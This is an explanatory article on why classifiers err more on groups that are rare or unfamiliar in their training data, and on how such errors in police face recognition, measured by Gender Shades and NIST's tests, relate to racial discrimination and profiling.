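# How classifiers fail on underrepresented and unfamiliar inputs, and how those failures lead to racial discrimination

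## Classifiers, face recognition and racial profiling: the basic ideas

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo, to a category, or decides whether two inputs match. Developers train it on examples, and it tends to make more mistakes on people and conditions that those examples covered poorly. Police forces use face recognition, a classifier that decides whether two faces match, to identify unknown people. Many researchers and campaigners believe that its mistakes lead to racial discrimination. In their view, the program errs more often on members of a group that was rare in its training data, and when officers act on these errors, innocent people from that group come under suspicion more often than other innocent people do.

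Writing in Scientific American, one group of researchers reported that police agencies with automated face recognition arrest Black people disproportionately. They put this down to several factors, among them the lack of Black faces in training data and too much faith in the software. The arrest pattern is their finding and the explanation is their belief, and a lopsided arrest record can have other causes. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) contains a more technical version of the claim, in which a raised false positive rate for one group can lead to wrongful suspicion and increased surveillance. A good deal hangs on that "can". Between a set of training photos and an arrest lie at least six steps:

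1. Developers collect training images, usually from the web, and some groups supply far fewer of them than others.
2. The trained program gives each pair of face images a score for how alike they are. Two strangers from a poorly covered group may get a score that is too high.
3. Someone at the vendor or the police force chooses the threshold, the score that counts as a match. A strict choice discards most of the inflated scores.
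4. The system searches a database, comparing one face with thousands or millions of others. Every extra face is another chance of a lookalike.
5. A trained examiner or an officer looks at the result and accepts or rejects it.
6. Police act: they look for other evidence, show a photo to a witness, stop someone or make an arrest.

An error that starts in the training data can grow or disappear at any later step, and each step can add its own bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives an example from the search step. If one group makes up more of the database, its members are falsely matched more often, because the database holds more faces that resemble theirs. This would happen even with perfectly balanced training data.

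### From examples to a decision

A camera can be programmed to take a picture when someone smiles. Its developers start with thousands of photos that people have labelled "smiling" or "not smiling". A training procedure uses these photos to adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers move closer to the labels, without anyone writing a rule for what a smile is. The trained program gives each new photo a score from 0 to 1, such as 0.8, and the camera takes the picture if the score is above a threshold the developers choose, such as 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would make the camera miss faint smiles, and a threshold of 0.2 would make it photograph frowns too.

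A face matcher learns from pairs of images. Training raises the score when both images show one person and lowers it when they show two, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the number of parameters to adjust at tens of millions in most publicly available systems. What comes out is a network that turns a face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template or an embedding. The similarity score then compares two templates. A common formula is cosine similarity:

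s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the templates of two images. The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Commercial systems use their own scales. According to UK Parliament POST, the British Parliament's science office, some police live camera systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 measures only resemblance and does not mean there is a 60% probability that two images show the same person. What it implies depends on how often strangers score as high.

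Most people a police face recognition system scans had no photo in its training data. The system still works on them because what it learned from telling other faces apart carries over to theirs. Less carries over for groups with few faces in the training data.

### Few examples and unfamiliar conditions

An underrepresented group is one whose members make up a small share of the training examples. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects photos of women until she has equal numbers of women and men, and the detector improves. Careful sampling does not prevent underrepresentation. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a sample that matches the population will still contain few examples of that group, and the program will probably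 be less reliable for it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. If the smile detector was trained on daylight portraits, it may fail on men and women alike at a candlelit dinner. Engineers call a photo out-of-distribution if it differs greatly from all the training examples. For face recognition, the usual shift is from clear, front-facing pictures to dim or side-on ones. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an article in which Daniel Ho, Emily Black and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford call this "domain shift". They also describe "institutional shift", in which organisations use the same output differently, as when police departments in different places set different thresholds.

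Underrepresentation and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A classifier trained on people in Boston and then used in Indianapolis encounters a different population, which may include groups that were rare in its training data. Suresh and Guttag classify both the change in population and the scarcity of some groups as "representation bias". The remedies still differ, since adding photos of women to the training data won't make up for poor lighting. The problems also compound each other. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports negligible differences between groups on passport photos but large ones on stills and video from security cameras.

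Some unfair results have neither cause. In the same imagined office, a colleague of the engineer trains a program to rate job candidates, using past scores from human assessors. The program gives women low ratings. He too collects more examples of women, but the ratings don't improve because the assessors' scores were unfair to women and the new examples include more of those scores.

### Verification, search and the two kinds of error

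Facial recognition technology has no universally accepted definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), but its core is verifying or identifying a person. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares two images to determine whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, and passport gates use it too. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with every face in a database of known faces (the gallery). The possible matches it returns form the candidate list. Some systems return no candidates if no score reaches the threshold. Others always return a fixed number, such as the ten closest faces, so if the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, all ten will be other people.

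Either task can go wrong in two ways. A false match (a false positive) is a report that images of two different people show the same person. A false non-match (a false negative) is a failure to match two images of one person. Testers measure them with three rates:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that score below it.
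- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) applies to searches: it is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone above the threshold.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

An error gap is the difference or ratio between two groups in one of these rates. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the largest public tests of face recognition, calls it a demographic differential. It matters whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a system errs on 2% of men and 4% of women, and a new version errs on 1% and 2%, the difference has halved but the ratio is still two.

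Who a mistake harms depends on the task. Patrick Grother, the lead author of NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects, said that a false non-match in a one-to-one check "might be merely an inconvenience", since the phone stays locked and its owner tries again. A false match in a one-to-one check lets in an impostor, which is a danger to the owner of the phone or the operator of the gate. In a police search, a false non-match leaves a culprit unidentified, which is a problem for the police and the victim. A false match, in Grother's words, "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates", and it harms somebody who may know nothing about the search. By March 2026, US police had wrongly arrested at least nine people, most of them Black, after such misidentifications.

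### Three police uses

British police distinguish three uses of face recognition, and the distinction serves for other countries too.

A retrospective search, made after an event, starts from a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera or a phone. In Britain the gallery is mostly the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports more than 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator compares the results by eye and passes a confirmed match to an investigator. American police often turn to a witness as well. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence: police search a gallery of driver's licence or booking photos, put the top result or an examiner's pick in a photo lineup, and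 may arrest the person directly if the witness chooses that photo. Because the search selected the photo for its likeness to the culprit, a witness can choose it honestly and still be wrong. An Indiana law, in force since 2026, forbids such a lineup unless police have other evidence against the person.

Live face recognition scans the faces of everyone who walks past a camera and compares them with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police want to find. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, by UK Parliament POST's count, and 13 of the 43 police forces there were using the technology by March 2026. When the system raises an alert, a nearby officer decides whether to approach the person, and needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest. The officer decides in the street, often within moments, and so has less chance to check the match than an investigator at a desk.

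In the third use, an officer photographs someone in person and a phone app searches for their identity. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use such an app for people who cannot or will not say who they are. In the United States, immigration agents carry one called Mobile Fortify. The opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using it on people they encountered during a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to give local police an app that checks immigration status by face, potentially at more than a thousand agencies.

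A false match can harm a different innocent person in each of these uses. In a retrospective search, it is someone in the gallery, who may live hundreds of miles from the crime. With live cameras, it is a passer-by. With the phone app, it is someone the officer chose to scan, so a human has made a selection before the software runs.

Britain has no statute written specifically for police use of face recognition. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two pilots of live face recognition. In November 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to legislate and set up an independent oversight body.

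### What counts as racial profiling

In everyday speech, racial profiling means that police single someone out because of race or ethnicity rather than evidence about that person. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* finds no universal definition in international human rights law, but identifies four elements that existing definitions share: law enforcement authorities do the profiling; they lack objective criteria or a reasonable justification; they act on grounds of race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin, alone or together with grounds such as religion or sex; and they do so in settings such as immigration control or the fight against crime. The committee adopts a wording from a 2001 UN conference in Durban, under which police profile when they rely "to any degree" on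 race as the basis for investigating someone or for deciding that the person is involved in crime.

Those three words make the definition broad. An officer who stops a man partly for his skin colour and partly for his nervous manner has profiled him under the Durban wording, but might not have broken a rule against stops based solely on appearance.

The committee adds that the stereotypes behind profiling may be conscious or unconscious, and may belong to one officer or to an institution. Profiling therefore doesn't require malice, but race must be among the reasons for picking the person. A practice that ignores race but affects one group more heavily is not profiling. American lawyers call intentional unequal treatment "disparate treatment" and unequal effects "disparate impact". The UN committee objects to both, and its earlier guidance on counter-terrorism told states to avoid measures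 that discriminate "in purpose or effect".

A false match is usually a problem of unequal effects rather than of racial profiling. Suppose a police force runs every suspect's picture through the same software, with the same threshold and the same checks, and the software confuses Black faces more often than white ones. More innocent Black people will come under investigation, though no officer chose anyone by race. That burden is racially unequal, but calling it profiling stretches the word. The committee says that face recognition could be used to profile people by race and, separately, that differences in accuracy "may lead to discrimination". A force that learns of the gap and carries on as before is harder to excuse, but its officers are still tolerating an unequal effect, which is a different wrong from picking people out by race.

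An error gap can therefore exist without profiling. If a phone is easier for strangers to unlock when its owner is Asian, the error gap is a security fault, but no one has been stopped or searched. Profiling can also occur without a classifier. In October 2026 a federal judge, Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong, barred immigration agents in and around Los Angeles from detaining people solely because they look Latino. *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026) reports that she relied on body-camera footage, text messages with racial slurs and evidence of patrols that had no specific targets. The ruling is preliminary and the government has appealed. The stops it describes began with agents judging people by their appearance, and a phone app that made no errors would only have given those agents the correct names of people they had no lawful reason to detain.

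## Why errors gather on groups that are rare in the training data

The path from training photos to a wrongful arrest starts with the quantity that training makes smaller. This is nearly always the average loss over all examples, where the loss on one example measures how wrong the classifier's answer was. When the examples come from K groups, that average is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = α₁L₁(θ) + α₂L₂(θ) + … + α_K L_K(θ)

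Here θ stands for the parameters, L₁ is the average loss within group 1, and α₁ is that group's share of the training data. A group with a small share adds little to the sum, even if its average loss is high. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018)uses the term "representation disparity" for the result, in which the overall loss is low but the loss in some small group is high.

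### A 95% group and a 5% group

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 people, 9,500 from group A and 500 from group B. It misclassifies 2% of group A and 30% of group B. That is 190 errors in A and 150 in B, or 340 in total, so its overall accuracy is 96.6%. A buyer who saw only that figure would think the classifier works well and would not know that it misclassifies 30% of group B.

Further training can raise group B's error rate while improving overall accuracy. Suppose a change in the parameters would lower group A's error rate to 1% and raise group B's to 45%. Group A would have 95 fewer errors and group B 75 more, so the total would fall to 320 and accuracy would rise to 96.8%. If the loss counts errors, average-loss training favours this change, because group A is 19 times as large as group B and one percentage point of error in A therefore counts as much as 19 points in B.

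Errors gather on the smaller group only when the groups compete. If one setting of the parameters suits both groups, the average loss is lowest when both do well. Hashimoto and colleagues give a simple example of competition, in which a program must choose a single number and each group's loss is its distance from that number. One group sits at −1 and the other at 1. Choosing 0 would give each group a loss of 1, but if the group at −1 is larger, even by 51 to 49, choosing −1 gives the lowest average loss. The larger group then has a loss of 0 and the smaller one a loss of 2. Training a network with millions of parameters seldom involves such a stark trade-off, so whether a small group suffers has to be measured case by case.

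### Where a group's extra errors come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

The error gap between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in the three parts, which can add up or partly cancel.

Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample. If developers trained the same program on a fresh sample from the same population, some of its answers would change, especially for groups with few examples. Training on more examples from those groups reduces this error.

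Bias here has its statistical meaning, the error that remains because the model is too simple, as when one straight line has to fit two groups that follow different patterns. Adding examples from the smaller group pulls the line towards that group and away from the larger one, which shifts error onto the larger group without removing it. The proper remedy is a more flexible model.

Noise is the part of an outcome that no model could predict from the recorded information. Labels may contain random mistakes, or the recorded features may be less informative about one group. More examples of the same kind don't reduce noise, so developers have to record other information about each person or label the data more carefully.

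To estimate how much more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's error rate:

error(n) = c·n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, but the floor δ stays the same. One test used census records of 32,561 people and a program that predicted whether each person earned over $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced by 40% the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the program missed. Even with unlimited data, an estimated gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, as would a gap of about 8 points in the shares of men and women wrongly classed as high earners. Among executives and managers, the program missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men, possibly because the recorded variables explained managers' pay better for men.

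A group that is rare in the training data does not always have a high error rate. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, even though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%.

The scheme leaves out labels that are consistently unfair, like the assessors' scores in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. A classifier that copies such labels may look accurate, because the labels in the test set are unfair in the same way.

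In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether a group's share of the training data affects a classifier's accuracy on that group. They took classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments and retrained them on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share in steps from 0% to 100%. The X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whatever their share, even when the retraining data contained none. But accuracy on skin images from one collection was almost 10% lower when the retraining data contained no images from that collection.

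Before classifying an image, a network computes a list of numbers called its internal representation. Alloula and colleagues propose that if two groups with the same label get similar lists, what the network learns from one carries over to the other. They proved that if the distributions of the lists differ by at most ε (on a scale from 0 to 1), changing the groups' shares of the training data can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or angle of view raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

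These findings weaken the common assumption that training on equal numbers of examples from each group always helps. They do not justify neglecting small groups, because Alloula and colleagues used coarse divisions such as white and non-white, and the effects were up to ten times steeper when they trained all of a network's parameters. None of the tasks was face matching, so balanced training needs to be tested separately there.

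### Shortcuts: Waterbirds and CelebA

A dataset can include many people from every group and still have few with a particular combination of traits. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the 4,795 training images appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land, and 184 show a landbird over water, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). A classifier that judged only by the background would be right on 95% of the training images.

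Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation, and they call relying on it shortcut learning. A standard image network trained in the usual way, to minimize average loss, reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images with the same mix, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity photos, and the task was to say whether the person had blond hair. Women appear in 94% of the images labelled blond, according to *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), so a classifier can use a woman's face as a shortcut to "blond". Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, although about 42% showed men. A developer who checked only the balance of men and women would have seen little wrong.

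The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the exceptions. They seem to have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land individually, which did not help them classify new images of waterbirds on land. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but similar gaps appear in medicine. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports 90.8% average accuracy and 22.0% worst-group accuracy after ordinary training.

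### Training on the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their procedure, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

minimise over θ: max{L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_K(θ)}

At each step, the procedure raises the weight of groups with a high loss, so training concentrates on them. It requires a group label for every training image, but not when the classifier is in use.

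At first this achieved little. A large network can fit all its training examples, so the loss in every group drops to almost zero, leaving almost nothing to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group training ended with the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Worst-group training needed strong regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters, λ‖θ‖², and raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. They also tried stopping training early. The table shows accuracy on new images in percent, with the average first and the worst group second.

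| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, usual penalty | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 |
| Worst-group loss, usual penalty | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 |
| Worst-group loss, strong penalty | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

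Regularisation alone reduced accuracy on the small groups, because a regularised network can no longer fit every group and training on average loss favours the larger ones. Combined with the worst-group loss, regularisation raised accuracy on the small groups by tens of percentage points, while average accuracy fell modestly.

Accuracy also falls more for small groups when a classifier moves from training data to new data. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

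A simpler alternative is to sample examples from every group equally often. In a wider search over settings, this reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for worst-group training. On a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training. Both remedies depend on choosing the groups well. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares several ways of dividing the same data and finds that some lowered worst-group accuracy.

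### When badly served users leave

The shares in the average can change over time if a product's users supply its next training set. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this with a simple rule:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The higher a group's loss, the smaller the share of its users who stay. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the share of each group that leaves every round equals the program's error rate for that group. With error rates of 10% and 40%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users. The group with the higher error rate then makes up a fifth of the data, even though both groups join in equal numbers, and retraining on that data will give it even less weight.

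In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal size and similar accuracy. Chance made one slightly smaller, retraining favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared. To counter this, they used a robust training method that gives extra weight to any example with a high loss, so it needs no group labels. They then tested autocomplete programs on 1,000 paid volunteers, who retyped tweets in African-American or standard American English. Among those who retyped African-American English tweets, the new training raised the share willing to keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The researchers used such answers to simulate the long-run decline in users, which they did not observe directly.

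People in a police gallery cannot leave it, so the loop does not apply to police searches themselves. It could occur earlier, when a vendor trains on photos from people who choose to use its product. Hashimoto and colleagues also warned that their method was unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers, such as ones that predict criminality, because the "groups" it protects may not be the ones that suffer discrimination.

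### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

An input unlike anything in the training data brings a further difficulty, since a classifier may get it wrong and give no sign of doubt. Most classifiers compute a score f for each possible label and turn the scores into confidences:

confidence in label k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first label a confidence of 73%, and scores of 20 and 10 give it 99.995%.

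*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network gives increasingly confident predictions as inputs move away from its training data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so its scores follow straight lines within each of a finite number of regions. An input that moves steadily outwards eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, in almost every direction, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. This confidence comes from the input's distance from the training data, so it isn't evidence that the prediction is right. In a radial basis function network, an older design whose scores depend on closeness to training examples, confidence far from the data spreads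 evenly over the labels instead.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have limits, but they also measured a network's confidence on real images. They trained the network to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles, so confidence spread evenly across them would be 10% for each. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new pictures of those ten kinds, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise.

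Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly across all labels on noise images. Confidence dropped to 10% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on photos of other everyday things. A dim photo of a face is much more like a clear one than like noise, so this training may do little to reduce overconfidence on it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra label that receives the confidence on inputs far from the training data.

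A face matcher gives similarity scores instead of confidences in labels, so these proofs do not directly apply to it. It still has the same underlying weakness unless the developer adds a check that rejects poor images, because the similarity score does not show whether an image is unfamiliar.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 has changed

Much of the newer research tries to do without group labels, which are costly to collect and, for faces, often mean recording race. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) sorts the training images of each class into clusters of similar pictures, then tunes an image generator to produce more pictures like those in the small clusters. Training on the real and synthetic images together, then adjusting the network's last layer on a balanced synthetic set, gave worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Those figures are slightly below what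 Sagawa and colleagues reached with group labels in 2019, so the advance is in needing less information. Some claims to do without labels should also be checked, because *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to pick the final version of every method it compared, including those that train without them.

Larger models have not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can sort new images by a written description. Where only model size varied, larger versions gained an average of 2.6 percentage points on ordinary object recognition but lost 0.6 points on the CelebA group with the lowest accuracy. On a test with two shortcuts at once, they lost 4.2 points.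 The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did. Careful selection of the data also seemed to help. Models trained on one selected dataset scored 25 points higher on the two-shortcut test than models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, though the models also differed in design.

A good pretrained model can also learn a shortcut when it is later trained on skewed data. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares ways of using CLIP, a popular vision-language model. With written descriptions alone, a large version scored 66.9% on the CelebA group it classified least accurately. After researchers trained a simple classifier on top of it with CelebA's own images, average accuracy rose from 83.1% to 94.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 28.3%. The same step raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so it does not always do harm. Chatbots that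 accept images have had similar trouble. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best of 15 models correctly answered 37.1% of questions built around shortcuts, and extra training on such cases raised accuracy to 78.4%. The questions were based on mistakes by one of OpenAI's models, so they were hard by design, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

A recent result about thresholds may be the most useful one for face recognition. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set should contain the right label 90% of the time. With one threshold for everybody, an ordinary classifier's sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images from the worst-served group. This can happen because, as with average-loss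 training, a classifier can meet a target for the whole population almost entirely by serving the majority.

Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's figure by up to 34.5 points without retraining. The choice of training method changed that figure by up to 35.8 points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds. Better training still tended to make the sets smaller and therefore more informative. This approach requires knowing or estimating which groups are involved. It was tested on birds and hair colour, so the results show only that it might work for face matching.

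Reported gains for the worst group also deserve some suspicion, because that group is often tiny and researchers pick the best of many attempts. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines such gains for prompts, the written instructions given to language models. On a set of online comments, the apparent gain from choosing the best prompt was no larger than chance could produce. None of the four gains for particular groups carried over to either of two other models. The same problem can arise in image tests. In the version of Waterbirds described in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, the validation set, which researchers use to choose between models, contains 13 waterbirds on land, so a single bird changes that group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

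## Measured error gaps in face recognition

Outsiders can measure how often a commercial face recognition system errs on each group, but they usually cannot count how many faces from each group it was trained on, because companies seldom disclose their training photos. The Federation of American Scientists traces findings of different error rates between groups back more than 30 years. In 2011, researchers reported that algorithms developed in Western countries did better on white faces than on East Asian faces, while those developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces. The study that made the subject famous was published in 2018 and did not test face recognition.

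### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guess whether a photo shows a man or a woman. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin into six types, and counted the three darkest types as "darker". The table gives the percentage of people whose sex each program guessed wrongly.

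| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Face++ was at least as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. A test that compared only darker with lighter faces, or only women with men, would have understated its error rate on darker-skinned women.

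Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on newer versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had higher error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The Federation of American Scientists credits Microsoft's improvement to better-balanced training data. Bad publicity probably sped up the improvements, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so their programs might have been improving too.

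Neither study measured errors in identifying people. Face matching doesn't require classifying a person's sex, so a 35% error rate in guessing sex is not evidence that police software confuses one dark-skinned woman with another 35% of the time, although people have often cited it that way.

### NIST's 2019 study

To measure the equivalent gaps in face recognition, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). The photos came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Most met the standards for official portraits, and none came from the web or security cameras. The mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough stand-in for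 race and limited the countries to 24 with little long-distance immigration.

In the main experiment on false matches, 126 one-to-one algorithms each made 195 billion comparisons, pairing about 442,000 application photos with a similar number of photos of other people. The researchers had used mugshots to set each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people gave a false match. They then used that threshold for everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic papers had instead given each group its own threshold to equalise false matches and reported only the misses, which hides the gap in false matches.

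False match rates also depend on which people a test compares. Random pairing produces many easy comparisons, such as a young Polish man with an elderly Vietnamese woman, that hardly ever get a high score. When Grother and colleagues compared only people of the same sex, age group and country, false match rates rose more than tenfold.

The next table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons between people from the same country, all aged 35 to 50. Imperial-002 was one of the more accurate algorithms in the study. Yitu-003, from a Chinese company, was among the most accurate.

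| Country of birth | Imperial-002, women | Imperial-002, men | Yitu-003, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Ghana | 200 | 62 | 19 |
| China | 275 | 102 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 537 | 148 | 11 |
| Somalia | 4,898 | 676 | 251 |

Imperial-002 falsely matched pairs of Ghanaian men 18 times as often as pairs of Polish men, and pairs of Chinese men 30 times as often. Most other algorithms followed a similar pattern, with the highest false match rates for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and the lowest for Eastern Europeans. The gaps were often tenfold and sometimes more than a hundredfold. Most algorithms falsely matched women two to five times as often as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. On American mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people.

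Yitu-003 did not have a raised error rate for Chinese men, and neither did several other Chinese algorithms, including those from Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision. Their developers may have trained them on more East Asian faces. Yitu told a meeting in London in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photos of Chinese nationals. But algorithms from other Chinese developers, including SenseTime, had the usual high rates for East Asians, so being developed in China did not by itself prevent the problem. Yitu-003 also had a fairly low rate for West Africans, so its lower rates were not limited to Chinese faces. Grother and colleagues tested the algorithms as submitted and did not investigate causes, which the next section covers.

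Gaps in false non-matches were much smaller, usually less than threefold, and varied more between algorithms. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of false non-matches, and Asian people and American Indians had the highest. On the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. The researchers linked the change to image quality, because police take mugshots with a setup designed to capture every skin colour well.

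Black Americans in the mugshot tests had more false matches than white Americans and fewer misses. An algorithm could produce this combination by giving all pairs of Black faces slightly higher similarity scores, whether or not they show the same person. If testers counted only misses, the algorithm would seem to work better for Black Americans than for white Americans.

### What NIST's tables show now

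NIST has continued the tests, and developers had submitted more than 350 one-to-one algorithms by March 2026, according to Biometric Update. NIST's public table of error gaps, in *FRTE Demographics*, dates from March 2025. The table divides people by sex, five age groups and five regions of birth, which makes 50 groups. To measure false match rates, NIST compares only good portraits of two different people from the same group. It sets one threshold for each algorithm to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

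Because of that last rule, all the algorithms are compared at the same overall false match rate, and the better ones miss fewer true matches. The lowest miss rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and January 2025, when the leading algorithm missed 0.13% of true matches. This progress lets an owner choose a stricter threshold while still missing few true matches, but it reduces false matches only if the owner does so.

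The Federation of American Scientists analyzed the table and found that the top algorithm's false match rate was lowest for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, at about 1 in 15,000, and highest for West African women over 65, at about 1 in 50. The unrounded rates differ by a factor of 358. Even the lowest rate exceeded the overall target of 3 in 100,000, probably because people of the same sex, age and region look more alike than people paired at random.

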